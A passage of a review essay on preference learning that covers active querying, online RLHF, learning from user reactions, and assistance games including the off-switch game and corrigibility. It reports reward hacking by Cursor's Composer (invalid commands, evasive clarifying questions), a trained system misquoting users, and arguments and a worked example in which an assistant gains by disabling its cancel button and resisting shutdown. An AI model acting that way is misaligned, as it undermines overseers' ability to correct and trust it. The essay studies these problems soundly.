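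If the options must come from a fixed list, the method shortlists the real pairs that best match the constructed one and scores only those. On a data set of summaries of Reddit posts, this was about as accurate as scoring every pair and much faster. But the main experiments used synthetic data, one Reddit user's preferences and a simulated robot, so they don't show whether people find these comparisons easier.

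*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from the fact that people can't attend to everything at once. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may steer carefully around a laptop but pay little attention to the cup's distance from a person. If the robot treats the demonstrations as equally reliable on both points, it will waste its first questions correcting a false belief about how much distance from the person matters.

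The robot uses the variation across demonstrations to detect which relevant features the teacher neglected, and a language model classifies other features, such as the distance to an apple on the table, as irrelevant. The robot then revises its starting belief. It keeps what it learned about the laptop, discards what it learned about the person, and assumes the apple hardly matters. When it chooses questions by information gain, it tends to pick pairs that differ in how close the cup gets to the person, because it is still uncertain how much that distance matters.

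The robot also tells the person which feature it is unsure about and asks them to focus on it. It then interprets the answer as if the person had considered only that feature.

In simulations, the edited starting belief improved the learned behaviour by 13% after five questions and 11% after ten, compared with standard active querying. The largest improvement in any setup was 31%, after four questions. Twelve people then tried versions with and without the edited belief, and with and without the explanations. Both features significantly improved what the robot learned, and each helped more when combined with the other. Participants found questions easier with the explanations but did not significantly prefer the versions that included them.

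The user study tested the method under easier conditions than it would face in real use. The researchers gave participants the objectives, such as keeping the mug upright and away from the person, and told the robot which feature it had yet to learn. In simulation, when the robot had to identify the missing feature itself, it sometimes discarded good information about a feature that the demonstrations had covered well.

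### Questions in words

A language model can ask about almost anything, so it can't score every possible question. It also has no ready-made list of reward functions. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) has the model write a list of each. Its main test is the game 20 Questions, in which the model must identify something, such as a celebrity, from yes-or-no answers.

At each turn, the model proposes a varied batch of celebrities and checks each one against every earlier answer. The check is necessary because models often suggest names that contradict those answers. For example, GPT-4o-mini suggested Rosa Parks after an earlier answer had established that the person was male. The method treats the remaining names as equally likely. The model then proposes several questions and estimates, for each name, the probability of each answer. The method uses these probabilities to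 calculate each question's information gain, asks the question with the highest gain, and repeats the process with the new answer.

Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a list of people that includes Barack Obama and Elvis Presley. Asking whether the person is European scores 0.97 − 0.17 = 0.80 bits. Asking whether they prefer thrash metal to death metal scores 0.89 − 0.88 = 0.01 bits. The answer to the second question is nearly as hard to predict as the answer to the first, but it would still be hard to predict even if the person's identity were known, so it reveals almost nothing about who they are.

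With GPT-4o as the questioner, the success rates on 100 celebrities were:

| How the model chose its questions | Celebrities identified |
|---|---|
| Wrote the next question directly | 45% |
| Picked the candidate it judged most informative | 50% |
| Used information gain, without checking names against earlier answers | 52% |
| Reasoned in writing, then asked | 63% |
| Picked the candidate with the least predictable answer | 64% |
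| Used information gain, with the check | 86% |

Across all the models and categories, the full method beat direct questioning by an average of 37 percentage points, but it is slower. One model took about two and a half hours to play 100 games with the full method, compared with 26 minutes with direct questioning. All the models date from 2024, and newer ones may keep better track of earlier answers without this help.

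A second test involved preferences, which are harder to identify than celebrities. The model asked five multiple-choice questions and then recommended ten films. Choosing questions by information gain led to better recommendations than direct questioning, but choosing those with the least predictable answers did not. An unpredictable answer may be irrelevant. For example, a person's favourite ice cream is hard to predict but reveals nothing about their taste in films. Another language model simulated the users and rated the films, so the test leaves out the boredom and inconsistency of real people.

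*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses other people's preferences to learn more from each answer a user gives. A new user who asks an assistant about back pain might want clinical detail or plain advice, and there is no history to show which. But preferences tend to go together, and people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too.

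The system first learns these correlations from complete profiles of earlier users. When a new user arrives, it starts from the population's preferences and asks about the preference that would reveal the most about the others. It uses each answer to update its predictions for every other preference. If a user strongly rejects a conversational tone, for instance, it may ask next about formal definitions. After five questions it predicts the whole profile, and a separate language model uses that profile to write the response.

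The researchers scored responses on a scale from 0%, for a generic response, to 100%, for one written with the user's true profile. Across four sets of medical, mathematical and everyday reasoning problems, the method averaged 80.8%, compared with 68.5% for a much larger language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions. The larger model mostly asked a fixed list of questions. In one medical example, it asked eight users with different preferences the same first three questions.

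However, most of the method's score came from knowing what people generally want. Assuming that every user had average preferences scored 75.5% without asking any questions. Five questions added about five points, and choosing them adaptively instead of at random saved only about one question per user. The users were simulated, and they cared about only two to four of the preferences on the list. Questions may matter more for people whose preferences are far from average.

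### What questions cost

Asking a question can take up a user's time and still lead to a worse response. Bose and colleagues cite an evaluation of leading models in which 29% of attempts to find out a user's preferences led to responses that suited the user less than a generic response would. A designer should therefore compare any system that asks questions with one that asks none.

Comparisons also take thought, even when they require little physical effort. Merker and colleagues compared their participants with an earlier group who had taught a robot by moving its arm. On a standard workload questionnaire, answering comparisons scored 3.8 for physical demand, and moving the arm scored 31.7. Overall workload scores were closer, at 17.4 and 24.2, and that difference could be due to chance.

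A further objection is that a question can suggest its own answer. Suppose the meal assistant asks, "Would you like to eat something healthy tonight?" This wording might raise the chance of choosing salad from 88% to 95% for a user who cares about health, and from 12% to 40% for one who cares about taste. If the user chooses salad, the assistant's belief that the user cares about health should rise to 70%, but an assistant that ignores the effect of its wording will raise it to 88%. To correct this, the designers have to measure the effect and include it in the response model. The question's information gain then falls from 0.47 bits to 0.28, and the assistant can look for a more neutral question.

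Merker and colleagues' explanations carry a related risk, because telling people to focus on one feature may lead them to give it more weight than they otherwise would. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features without guidance. In simulations where the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, the robot's performance with explanations rose at first and then declined. The robot learned about that feature from the answers, but not how to trade it off against the rest. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's focus as the robot learns, but have not tested this.

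When Bose and colleagues made their simulated users more talkative, the system trained by reinforcement learning began to claim that users had said things they hadn't, and the simulated users accepted these claims. A real person might object, though perhaps not if they were tired or agreeable.

Designers can detect some of these effects by wording the same question differently for different users and comparing the answers. A large difference would show that the wording matters, but not which wording drew answers closer to what people wanted before they were asked.

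## Collecting feedback while the system trains

As a system trains on people's answers, its behaviour changes, so there are new things to ask them about. A meal assistant that began by suggesting salads and pizzas may, after a week of training, mostly suggest soups, which its user has never compared. With *offline feedback*, the designers collect all the answers before training starts. With *online feedback*, they keep collecting answers about the system's current behaviour throughout training.

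Researchers often recommend online feedback and active querying together, but either can work without the other. If the assistant asks about two of this week's soups chosen at random, it is collecting online feedback without active querying. It could also query actively without online feedback, by searching last year's menus for the most informative pair. The evidence is stronger for online feedback than for active querying.

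### Backflips and endless rallies

The system that Christiano and colleagues built in 2017 ran three processes in parallel:

1. The policy acted in a game or a simulated robot, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to earn more of the predicted reward.
2. The program cut pairs of one- to two-second clips from this behaviour and sent them to a person, who picked the better clip, called them equal, or said they could not compare them.
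3. The program refitted its reward model to the comparisons it had collected.

In their best-known result, a simulated robot learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, although nobody had a reward function for that behaviour. It learned from 900 comparisons, which took the researchers less than an hour.

To find out which parts of the system mattered, Christiano and colleagues removed them one at a time. A program that knew the true score answered the questions in place of a person. When all the questions came at the start of training, the agent playing Pong, a simple table tennis game, sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. It kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The clips showed only early play, so the reward model had learned just part of the objective, and the policy maximised that part. If the questions had continued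 during training, somebody could have compared a clip of the long rally with a clip of a winning shot.

Active querying did less well. The program sampled ten times as many pairs as it needed and selected for feedback those on which its three reward models' predictions differed most. Christiano and colleagues call this a crude approximation of how useful each question would be, and found that on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

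The online feedback followed changes in the policy, but it would have been slow to follow changes in what the person wanted. The program asked questions less often as training went on, about half as often by the time it had trained for twice as long. This makes sense for a fixed goal, but somebody who changed their mind late in training would have had few chances to say so. In Pong and the other video games, the reward model learned from only the latest 3,000 comparisons so that new ones carried enough weight. Even there, the person's earlier answers would have outnumbered the new ones at first.

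### Ten times fewer labels

A team at Google DeepMind tested both ideas on a language model with nine billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compared four algorithms:

- **Offline RLHF** collects every comparison on the starting model's responses, fits a reward model, and then trains the language model against it.
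- **Periodic RLHF** pauses after every 25,600 comparisons, retrains both models from their starting points, and collects the next comparisons on the new model's responses.
- **Online RLHF** makes a small update to both models after every 64 comparisons.
- **Information-directed exploration** is online RLHF with active querying.

Earlier online methods tended to improve for a while and then get much worse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this with an *affirmative nudge*, a small positive number ε that they add to the training signal for each response:

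Signal = P(the response beats its partner) − ½ + ε

A positive signal makes the response more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose the reward model gives one response a 70% chance of beating another. Without the nudge, the signals are +0.2 and −0.2. A nudge of ε = 0.01 changes them to +0.21 and −0.19. This may help because making a response less likely must make something else more likely, and that could be text the reward model was never trained to score. The nudge tilts training slightly towards the kind of text the model already writes.

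Active querying also requires estimating where the reward model is uncertain. Asghari and colleagues added 100 small networks, each combining a fixed random part with a trainable part. Training makes their predictions more similar for familiar kinds of response, but the random parts keep them different for unfamiliar ones. For each prompt, the language model generates 16 responses, and the system selects for feedback the pair whose predicted winner varies most across the 100 networks. This is the disagreement measure from 2017, applied to many more models.

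In one example, the prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The lowest-scoring pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The highest-scoring pair was "positive" and "Neutral", so a person's choice between them would show which reading they thought was right.

Information-directed exploration matched the performance of offline RLHF with fewer than 20,000 comparisons instead of 200,000. This tenfold reduction reflects both online feedback and active querying. Online RLHF is the fairest baseline for testing active querying because it trains in nearly the same way but selects two of the 16 responses at random for comparison. Information-directed exploration outperformed it, so actively choosing which responses to compare helped.

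The effect of online feedback is harder to isolate because online RLHF differs from offline RLHF in other ways. It includes the nudge, and it trains on the responses that the reward model scores highest and lowest, while offline RLHF trains on random pairs. Periodic RLHF is a cleaner comparison because it trains much like offline RLHF but on fresher responses. It did much better than offline RLHF, which is good evidence that fresh feedback helps by itself.

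Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold reduction in the number of comparisons needed, from one billion with offline RLHF to one million. They extrapolated this figure by fitting a simple curve to each algorithm's results and extending it. For offline RLHF, they extended the curve to 5,000 times the 200,000 comparisons in the experiment, so small errors in its shape could change the projection enormously.

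In this experiment, a larger reward model, which Google had trained on real human feedback, simulated people's choices using the Bradley–Terry formula. The learner used the same formula, so its response model was exactly right. The simulator was also used to score the final results, and its preferences stayed the same throughout. The gain from online feedback therefore came entirely from keeping up with changes in the language model, and the experiment doesn't show how well the method would adapt to a person whose preferences change.

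### A strong case for random questions

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reached a much less favourable conclusion about active querying. The researchers trained four language models with between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters to be harmless, helpful, or good at following instructions. Both versions of their system used online feedback, so they differed only in how questions were chosen. Other AI models again gave the feedback in place of people.

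They used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which adjusts the language model to make preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones, without fitting a separate reward model. The active version first picked the prompts for which the language model's output was most uncertain. It then picked the pairs of responses with the biggest gap in implied reward, which was inferred from how far training had shifted the probability of each response.

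Active querying had no consistent advantage over choosing pairs at random. When GPT-5 judged the 7-billion-parameter model, the version trained on random pairs beat the starting model 55% of the time, and the active version 49%. The active version did better in some other combinations of model and judge. Each cycle of querying and updating took 181 seconds for the active version and 9 seconds for the random one.

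Active querying seemed to make training more stable in some fragile settings. When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B to be harmless, random querying lowered its average score on general ability tests by about 10 points with one judge and 12 with another, because some runs collapsed. Active querying hardly changed the scores. But a different model learning to follow instructions lost 9 points on average with active querying and gained 1 with random querying. Each average covers only three runs, so one collapse can change it a lot.

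The collapses also show a limit of online feedback. In one case, Gemma-2B's responses shrank from an average of about 206 characters to nothing. By step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the judge preferred the trained model to the original more than 70% of the time. Online feedback can correct a reward model that has not yet seen the system's new behaviour, but it can't help if the judge itself prefers empty responses.

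### Why the two studies disagree

The most obvious explanations are that Oh and colleagues used smaller models and that DPO leaves less room for active querying. A third study, *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026), makes both less likely. It also used DPO, on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and found that active querying helped.

Their system keeps a separate group of reward models. For each prompt, the language model writes 20 responses, and each reward model votes for the best. If the votes are badly split, the system requests a real label. If the votes mostly agree, the reward models supply the label. The language model trains on both kinds of label, but the reward models train only on real ones so that they don't learn from their own predictions.

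One model trained this way scored 15.3% on a standard instruction-following test with about 31,500 real labels, while ordinary online DPO scored 12.9% with 64,000. Some of that gain could have come from the free extra labels, so, using a different model, Singhal and colleagues also tried choosing the same share of prompts for real labels at random. The version that used the votes had a higher average win rate over three runs at every label budget they compared.

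| | Asghari and colleagues | Oh and colleagues | Singhal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 9 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
| What the system looks for | Disagreement about which response would win | Uncertainty about what to write, then a large gap in reward | Disagreement about which response is best |
| Separate reward models | Yes | No | Yes |
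| Active querying compared with random | Better | No consistent difference | Better |

The rule for choosing questions is probably a large part of the explanation. Disagreement between reward models is a reasonable sign that the system can't predict the user's answer and would learn from it. Uncertainty about what to write is a weaker sign, because a bedtime story can open in countless ways even when the system can predict exactly what kind of story the user likes. Choosing the pair with the largest gap in predicted reward may even be counterproductive, because the system already predicts the winner with confidence and learns much from the answer only if that prediction is wrong.

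In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) similarly argue that standard rules for choosing informative data do not suit preference comparisons. Their own rules needed fewer labels on real and synthetic data.

A separate reward model may also matter, because it can apply what it learns from one answer to many other responses. After each update, Asghari and colleagues' system uses its reward model to train on 64 further prompts without collecting feedback on them. Plain DPO trains the model only on the pair of responses in each comparison. Asghari and colleagues' best attempt at updating the language model without a reward model improved on offline RLHF but fell well short of their online method. None of the three studies varies the rule and the reward model separately, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

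Other papers report moderate gains from active querying. Ji, He and Gu (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, matched DPO with about half as many labels. Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, trained simulated robots on comparisons from several teachers and found only a modest gain from active querying. They kept uniform random sampling because it covers a broad range of behaviour without extra components.

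Whether such gains are worthwhile depends on how much human time a label takes. Three minutes of computing is a long time to save a three-second judgement about a clip, but a short time to save a doctor a half-hour judgement. Active querying also doesn't have to cause such a long delay, since the networks that Asghari and colleagues added increased their reward model's size by well under 5%.

Active querying has another drawback if people change their minds. Once the reward models agree on a subject, a system like Singhal and colleagues' stops asking the person about it and fills in the answers itself. If the person's view later changes, the reward models will still agree, and the system may never ask a question that reveals the change. Random questions waste some of the person's time, but they occasionally return to subjects on which the models already agree.

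### Learning from deployed users

Once people are using a system, their reactions can provide online feedback without anyone asking for it. Training on this feedback can also update the model's *weights*, its learned parameters, to reflect new preferences. If a system only stores a user's preferences as text and reads them before responding, its weights stay the same.

*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 1–3% of users rate responses directly, and that those who do often have extreme opinions. More users reveal what they think in their next message. An AI classifier found dissatisfaction in 12% of about 89,000 conversations with ChatGPT, and satisfaction in 5%.

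Wang and colleagues turned the complaints into training pairs. The response that annoyed the user became the rejected one, and the current model used the complaint to write a new response, which became the preferred one. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 48.7 to 51.7 on a test built from real users' requests. However, the researchers assumed that the new response was better without asking the user who complained.

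Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, learn from the follow-up message more directly. Suppose a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, gets "Yes, water is wet", and objects to the extra words. The same model rereads its response with the objection in view and recalculates how likely it would have been to write each word. The training signal for a word is the change:

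Signal = log P(word, knowing the follow-up) − log P(word, not knowing it)

"Water is wet" becomes less likely in light of the objection, so training discourages those words. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several models this way on 14,000 real conversations. An 8-billion-parameter model improved on every test they ran, rising from 49.3% to 51.9% on the instruction-following test that Singhal and colleagues used. A smaller model improved more on that test but got slightly worse at maths and coding. In further experiments, the method adapted a model to individual simulated users as they talked to it.

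The method treats the follow-up as evidence of what the user wanted all along. But someone who asks for a formal letter may read the draft and decide they prefer a friendly one. The training signal would be much the same as if the model had misunderstood them, and would make the model less likely to write a formal letter the next time someone asks for one.

It can also be hard to tell how widely a reaction should apply. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that one message may justify several changes, each suited to different situations, or no lasting change. If a user tells the meal assistant "less salt, my father is coming", the request may apply to tonight's meal, every dinner with the father, or all meals from now on.

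Some reactions are misleading. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) ran small language models for simulated periods of up to a year, training them each night on the day's attempts that seemed to have gone well. In one set of experiments, the models shopped for simulated users, and a second model judged from the users' reactions which attempts had succeeded. An early version of this second model mistook polite thanks for a sign of success. Three of the five shopping models trained with it collapsed after training on failed attempts on the first night.

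A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of five models performed close to the level of models trained on the true outcomes. But by day 60 they had dropped to the level of models that judged their own work, even though few failures were getting through. Kongsilp attributes this drop to too few lessons.

In a customer-service test, customers couldn't see whether the model had completed their request. The reader interpreted their reactions correctly, but in 80% of the attempts it approved, the model had failed and the customer had thanked it anyway. Better interpretation can't solve this problem, because the customers didn't know whether the model had succeeded.

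Companies already train widely used models on users' reactions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward signal. Cursor, which makes a code editor, updates its built-in AI model, Composer, much faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company collects reactions to the current version, turns them into rewards, adjusts the weights, tests the result and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the feedback concerns the version being trained.

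In tests with users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These changes are small, but they reflect the behavior of real users, which most research on online feedback simulates.

Training on live reactions also gave Composer new ways to earn reward without doing better work. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Clarifying questions normally help a system find out what someone wants, but Composer also learned to ask them to avoid making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

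A loop this fast could follow a change that many users share, such as a move to a new programming style, within days or even hours. But Composer's users share one set of weights, so a single programmer's change of mind has little effect on the model. Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations, which would give each group's preferences more influence, though colleagues' preferences could still outweigh those of a programmer who disagreed with them.

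## Acting while unsure of the objective

Composer asked questions to avoid risky edits, but a system whose reward depends on what the person wants has a better reason to ask. Researchers model the person and the machine as two players in a cooperative game to work out when the machine should ask, wait or defer to the person.

### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game for a person and a robot, now usually called an *assistance game*. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that represents what the person wants. The person knows θ, while the robot starts with only a prior over its values. They act in a shared environment, and each sees what the other does. The robot tries to maximise the person's reward throughout, and it gets better at this as it learns about θ.

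The more traditional approach learns a reward function first and optimises it afterwards. In the second stage, the system treats the learned function as correct, so it gains nothing by asking questions. In an assistance game, learning and acting happen together, so the robot can evaluate a question like any other action, by the reward it leads to. The meal assistant should ask "salad or pizza?" at the start because the answer makes a better dinner more likely. But if the user is about to write a shopping list, it may be better to wait and read that. Meanwhile, the assistant can do things that help with either meal, such as booking a delivery slot. It can also propose a salad and let the user cancel.

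The person also has a reason to teach the robot. In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. A robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a staple at 0.51 units and a paperclip at 0.49. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02 units. But a robot that started with no information about the person's preferences would infer a strong preference for staples and make 90, worth 45.9 units. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02 units, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50 units.

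### The off-switch game

A robot that has to fetch coffee will fail if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch even if nobody programmed it to value its own survival. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small assistance game to show how uncertainty about the objective can remove this incentive.

The robot is considering an action. It can take the action immediately, bypassing the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, by proposing the action and letting the person either approve it or switch the robot off. The argument for deferring has five premises:

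1. The robot's objective is to give the person what they want.
2. The robot thinks the action might be good for the person and might be bad.
3. The person knows which it is, and switches the robot off only if the action is bad.
4. Consulting the person costs nothing, and the game happens only once.
5. The person's decision is the robot's only further source of information about what they want.

If the robot acts immediately, the person gets both the good outcomes and the bad ones. If it switches itself off, they get neither. If it defers, they get the good outcomes and can use the off switch to replace each bad one with an outcome of value 0. Deferring is therefore the best choice unless the robot is certain.

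The argument depends on the link between the person's decision and the action's value. If people pressed the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing about the action's value from a press and would have no reason to allow it.

### How much error deference can tolerate

Suppose the meal assistant could order a week of salads. It estimates a 60% chance that the user would like this, which would be worth +10 units, and a 40% chance that they wouldn't, which would be worth −10. Ordering without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 units on average.

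If the assistant defers to a user who never makes mistakes, the order goes through only when it is good, which is worth 6 units. Now suppose the user gives the wrong answer at rate e, whether the order is good or bad. Deferring is then worth:

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 whenever e is below 0.4, so the assistant should defer even to a user who is wrong one time in three. The margin shrinks quickly as the assistant becomes more confident:

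| Confidence that the order is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Deferring wins if the error rate is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 − 10e | below 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 − 10e | below 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10e | below 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10e | never |

When the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are here, the assistant should defer if the user is wrong less often than its own best guess would be. An assistant that is completely certain gains nothing by deferring, and expects to do worse unless the user never makes mistakes.

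Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a Boltzmann model of the person instead of a fixed error rate, and a bell-shaped belief about the action's value, with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over the robot's next best option is then:

Advantage = σ² × S − |μ| × C

S is how sharply the chance of approval rises with the action's true value, averaged over the robot's belief, and C is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The case for deferring is stronger when the robot is uncertain and the person is discerning, and weaker when the robot has a strong prior belief or the person vetoes often. The paper gives a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool as a case where the car should not defer. The car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

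A robot that doubts everything isn't much use, so designers can't solve the problem by making it as unsure as possible. In the paper's simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Exaggerating the uncertainty strengthened the incentive to defer but lowered the value, and the loss was greater when the robot had more actions available.

If interrupting the user lowers the payoff by 1 unit, the assistant at 60% confidence should defer only if the error rate is below 30%, and the assistant at 99% confidence shouldn't defer at all, because even a perfect answer would gain it only 0.1 units. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, consider such penalties and also show what can happen when the game repeats. Suppose a robot has 100 rounds and two possible actions. It proposes the first, and the person tells it to shut down. The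 robot learns that this action is bad, but the other might be good, so it stays on to propose that one in the next round. Giving the person a third answer, "wait", fixes this, because an instruction to shut down then implies that neither action is worth taking. Freedman and Gleave point out that robots that fail in these ways usually pause or look for more information, and seldom take the action the person rejected.

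### Why a fixed goal makes the assistant stop asking

The original assistance game defines θ as "static", so on average the robot can only become more certain of it. Suppose the meal assistant makes the same decision about salads every week, and the user answers wrongly 5% of the time. The assistant starts at 60% confidence, asks, and gets a yes, which raises its confidence to 96.6%. The next week, ordering without asking is worth 9.3 units and deferring is worth 9.2, so an assistant that considers only the coming week stops asking.

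Now suppose the assistant assumes a 10% chance each week that the user's preference has reversed. Its confidence falls from 96.6% to 87.3% before the next order. Acting is then worth 7.5 units and deferring 8.2, so it asks again. However many times the user says yes, the assistant never starts a week more than 90% confident, and deferring is always worth at least half a unit more than acting.

If the user cancels the second order, the assistant that assumes a fixed goal falls back to 60% confidence and would still order the salads if it could, while the assistant that allows for change falls to 27% and stops.

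A designer can get this effect by using a filter that restores some uncertainty between answers, but has to choose a plausible rate at which the person's preferences change. If the rate is too high, the system might ask someone who has eaten the same lunch for 20 years to confirm it every week, which would soon become tiresome.

A person may also still be learning what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulates people who learn the value of their options by trying them. An assistant that modelled this learning helped, but one that assumed people already knew what they liked and chose accordingly, with some random error, could do worse than no assistant. For example, if a user is trying each dish on a menu once, an assistant that treats every order as a considered preference will misread most of them.

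Hudson (2025) points out in *Corrigibility Transformation* that a system with a partly learned goal can have a reason to avoid further updates, because it will usually achieve its present goal better by keeping that goal. A system is *corrigible* if it has no incentive to avoid proper updates or shutdown. Hudson's reasons for wanting corrigibility include changes in human preferences and mistakes in training.

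### When the machine's model is wrong

The off-switch argument assumes that the robot's prior and its model of the person are accurate, but people need an off switch most when something has gone wrong with the design. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) illustrates this with a robot that has a 10% chance of a programming error. A risky action is worth +2 half the time and −50 the other half, and a safe one is always worth 1. The error reverses a sign, so a faulty robot calculates that the risky action is worth either +2 or +54. Both values are higher than the safe action's, so nothing the person says can change the robot's decision.

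The faulty robot causes a loss of 50 units in 5% of cases, which lowers the average by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the person loses on average whatever instructions they give. Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. If designers hard-code the robot to obey, the person can ask for the safe action and shut the robot down if it does something else. This strategy is worth 0.9 units on average. The problem returns if the robot can avoid the situations in which the switch works.

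Designers can reduce the risk by giving the robot a richer model. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli and colleagues (2017) find that a robot whose model omits something the person cares about is less obedient than it should be, while one with irrelevant features in its model is more obedient. Suppose the meal assistant considers only health and taste, and the user cancels an order because it is too expensive. The assistant will probably treat the cancellation as a mistake. If its model had included price, along with several things the user doesn't care about, it would have given the cancellation more weight. In the study, robots with extra features still achieved more for the person than a robot that obeyed blindly. But extra features wouldn't have fixed the sign error in Carey's example.

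A robot can also be impossible to correct even when its programming has no errors. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot who build one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The first shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. The person adds one block, then the robot adds the other.

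Suppose the person wants the first shape and puts a block at the side. A standard robot assumes that people act as if they were working alone, in which case someone building the first shape would always place a block at the side, and someone building the second would do so half the time. If the robot gave the first shape a 25% chance beforehand, its belief rises only to 40%, so it puts a block on top and completes the wrong shape. When the starting belief is below one third, the person has no move that prevents this.

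Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have the robot interpret the move as a deliberate signal. Somebody who wanted the second shape could have ruled out the first by putting their block on top. Since the person didn't, the robot concludes that they want the first shape and puts its own block at the side. The calculation is fast, and the method is guaranteed to work whatever the robot initially believes, but only if the person is highly rational and loses nothing by signalling. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested it only on this block-building task.

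The premise that the person knows better can fail even if both players reason perfectly. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which an assistant has code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows whether their computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system the code is for. The payoffs are:

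| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 | +5 |

All four combinations are equally likely. If the assistant always asks permission but cannot say which code it has, the user should approve only on the new system, for an average of 1 unit. The average rises to 1.75 units if the assistant runs the old-system code without asking and asks only about the new-system code. Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the person more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant defer less often when both play optimally. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) prove that an assistance-game system shuts down when it should under four conditions, one of which is that the system knows what the person observes.

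### Fully updated deference

The best-known objection to relying on uncertainty is that a machine no longer has a reason to defer to people once it has "fully updated", or learned everything it can about their goals. An article on the forum LessWrong, *updated deference*, argues that a machine that foresees this has a reason to resist being switched off even while it is still unsure. Its better option is to avoid being shut down, learn people's goals by observing them, and then pursue those goals itself.

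In the salad example, suppose the assistant could disable the cancel button, study the user's old messages, and then make the right decision 99% of the time. Disabling the button would be worth 6 − 10 × 0.01 = 5.9 units, while deferring to a user who errs 5% of the time is worth 5.5, so the assistant should disable it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that other sources of information could create this incentive.

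It is hard to remove the incentive by making the user's goals impossible to learn. The assistant defers because it expects the user's decisions to reflect what they want, but that same expectation lets it learn their goals by watching them. If the user's behaviour revealed nothing about their goals, an objection would reveal nothing either. If no evidence could settle the assistant's doubts, it would average over the possible goals and act as if it had a fixed one.

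One reply is that a machine with an accurate model is right to stop deferring. In the example, the user gets the right groceries more often when the assistant ignores the cancel button. A commenter on Freedman and Gleave's article argues that the danger comes from errors in the machine's prior or in its model of how people behave. This seems right but isn't very reassuring, since every model of a person contains errors. If the assistant misunderstands how the user's messages relate to their wishes, it will misinterpret their complaints in the same way, and the cancel button will no longer work.

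Changing goals weaken the objection that a machine will have little reason to consult a person once it has learned what they want. The machine can't finish learning about someone who keeps changing, so it will always have some reason to consult them, provided its model allows for change. But a machine that could predict a person's changes of mind more reliably than the person could report them would again have little reason to ask. It would also depend on its model of how people change, which is at least as hard to get right as a model of what they want now.

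In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi proposes five objectives in strict order of priority instead of relying on uncertainty alone. Deference to people is one of those ranked above the task reward, so the machine has a reason to defer even when it is sure that the person is wrong. This avoids the objection, but it gives up the flexibility that lets the self-driving car ignore the toddler.

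### AssistanceZero and larger games

For years, researchers could solve only very small assistance games, with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues built one with more than 10^400 possible goals in *AssistanceZero* (2025). A person and an assistant build a house together in a simplified version of Minecraft, but only the person can see the plan. Both players gain a point when either one correctly places or removes a block, and both lose a point when either one makes a mistake.

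PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, did badly. Its reward was very noisy, and the clearest pattern early in training was that placing blocks usually lost points, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates prediction from planning. A neural network uses what has happened so far to predict the finished house and the person's next moves. The program then uses these predictions to simulate the results of different actions before choosing one.

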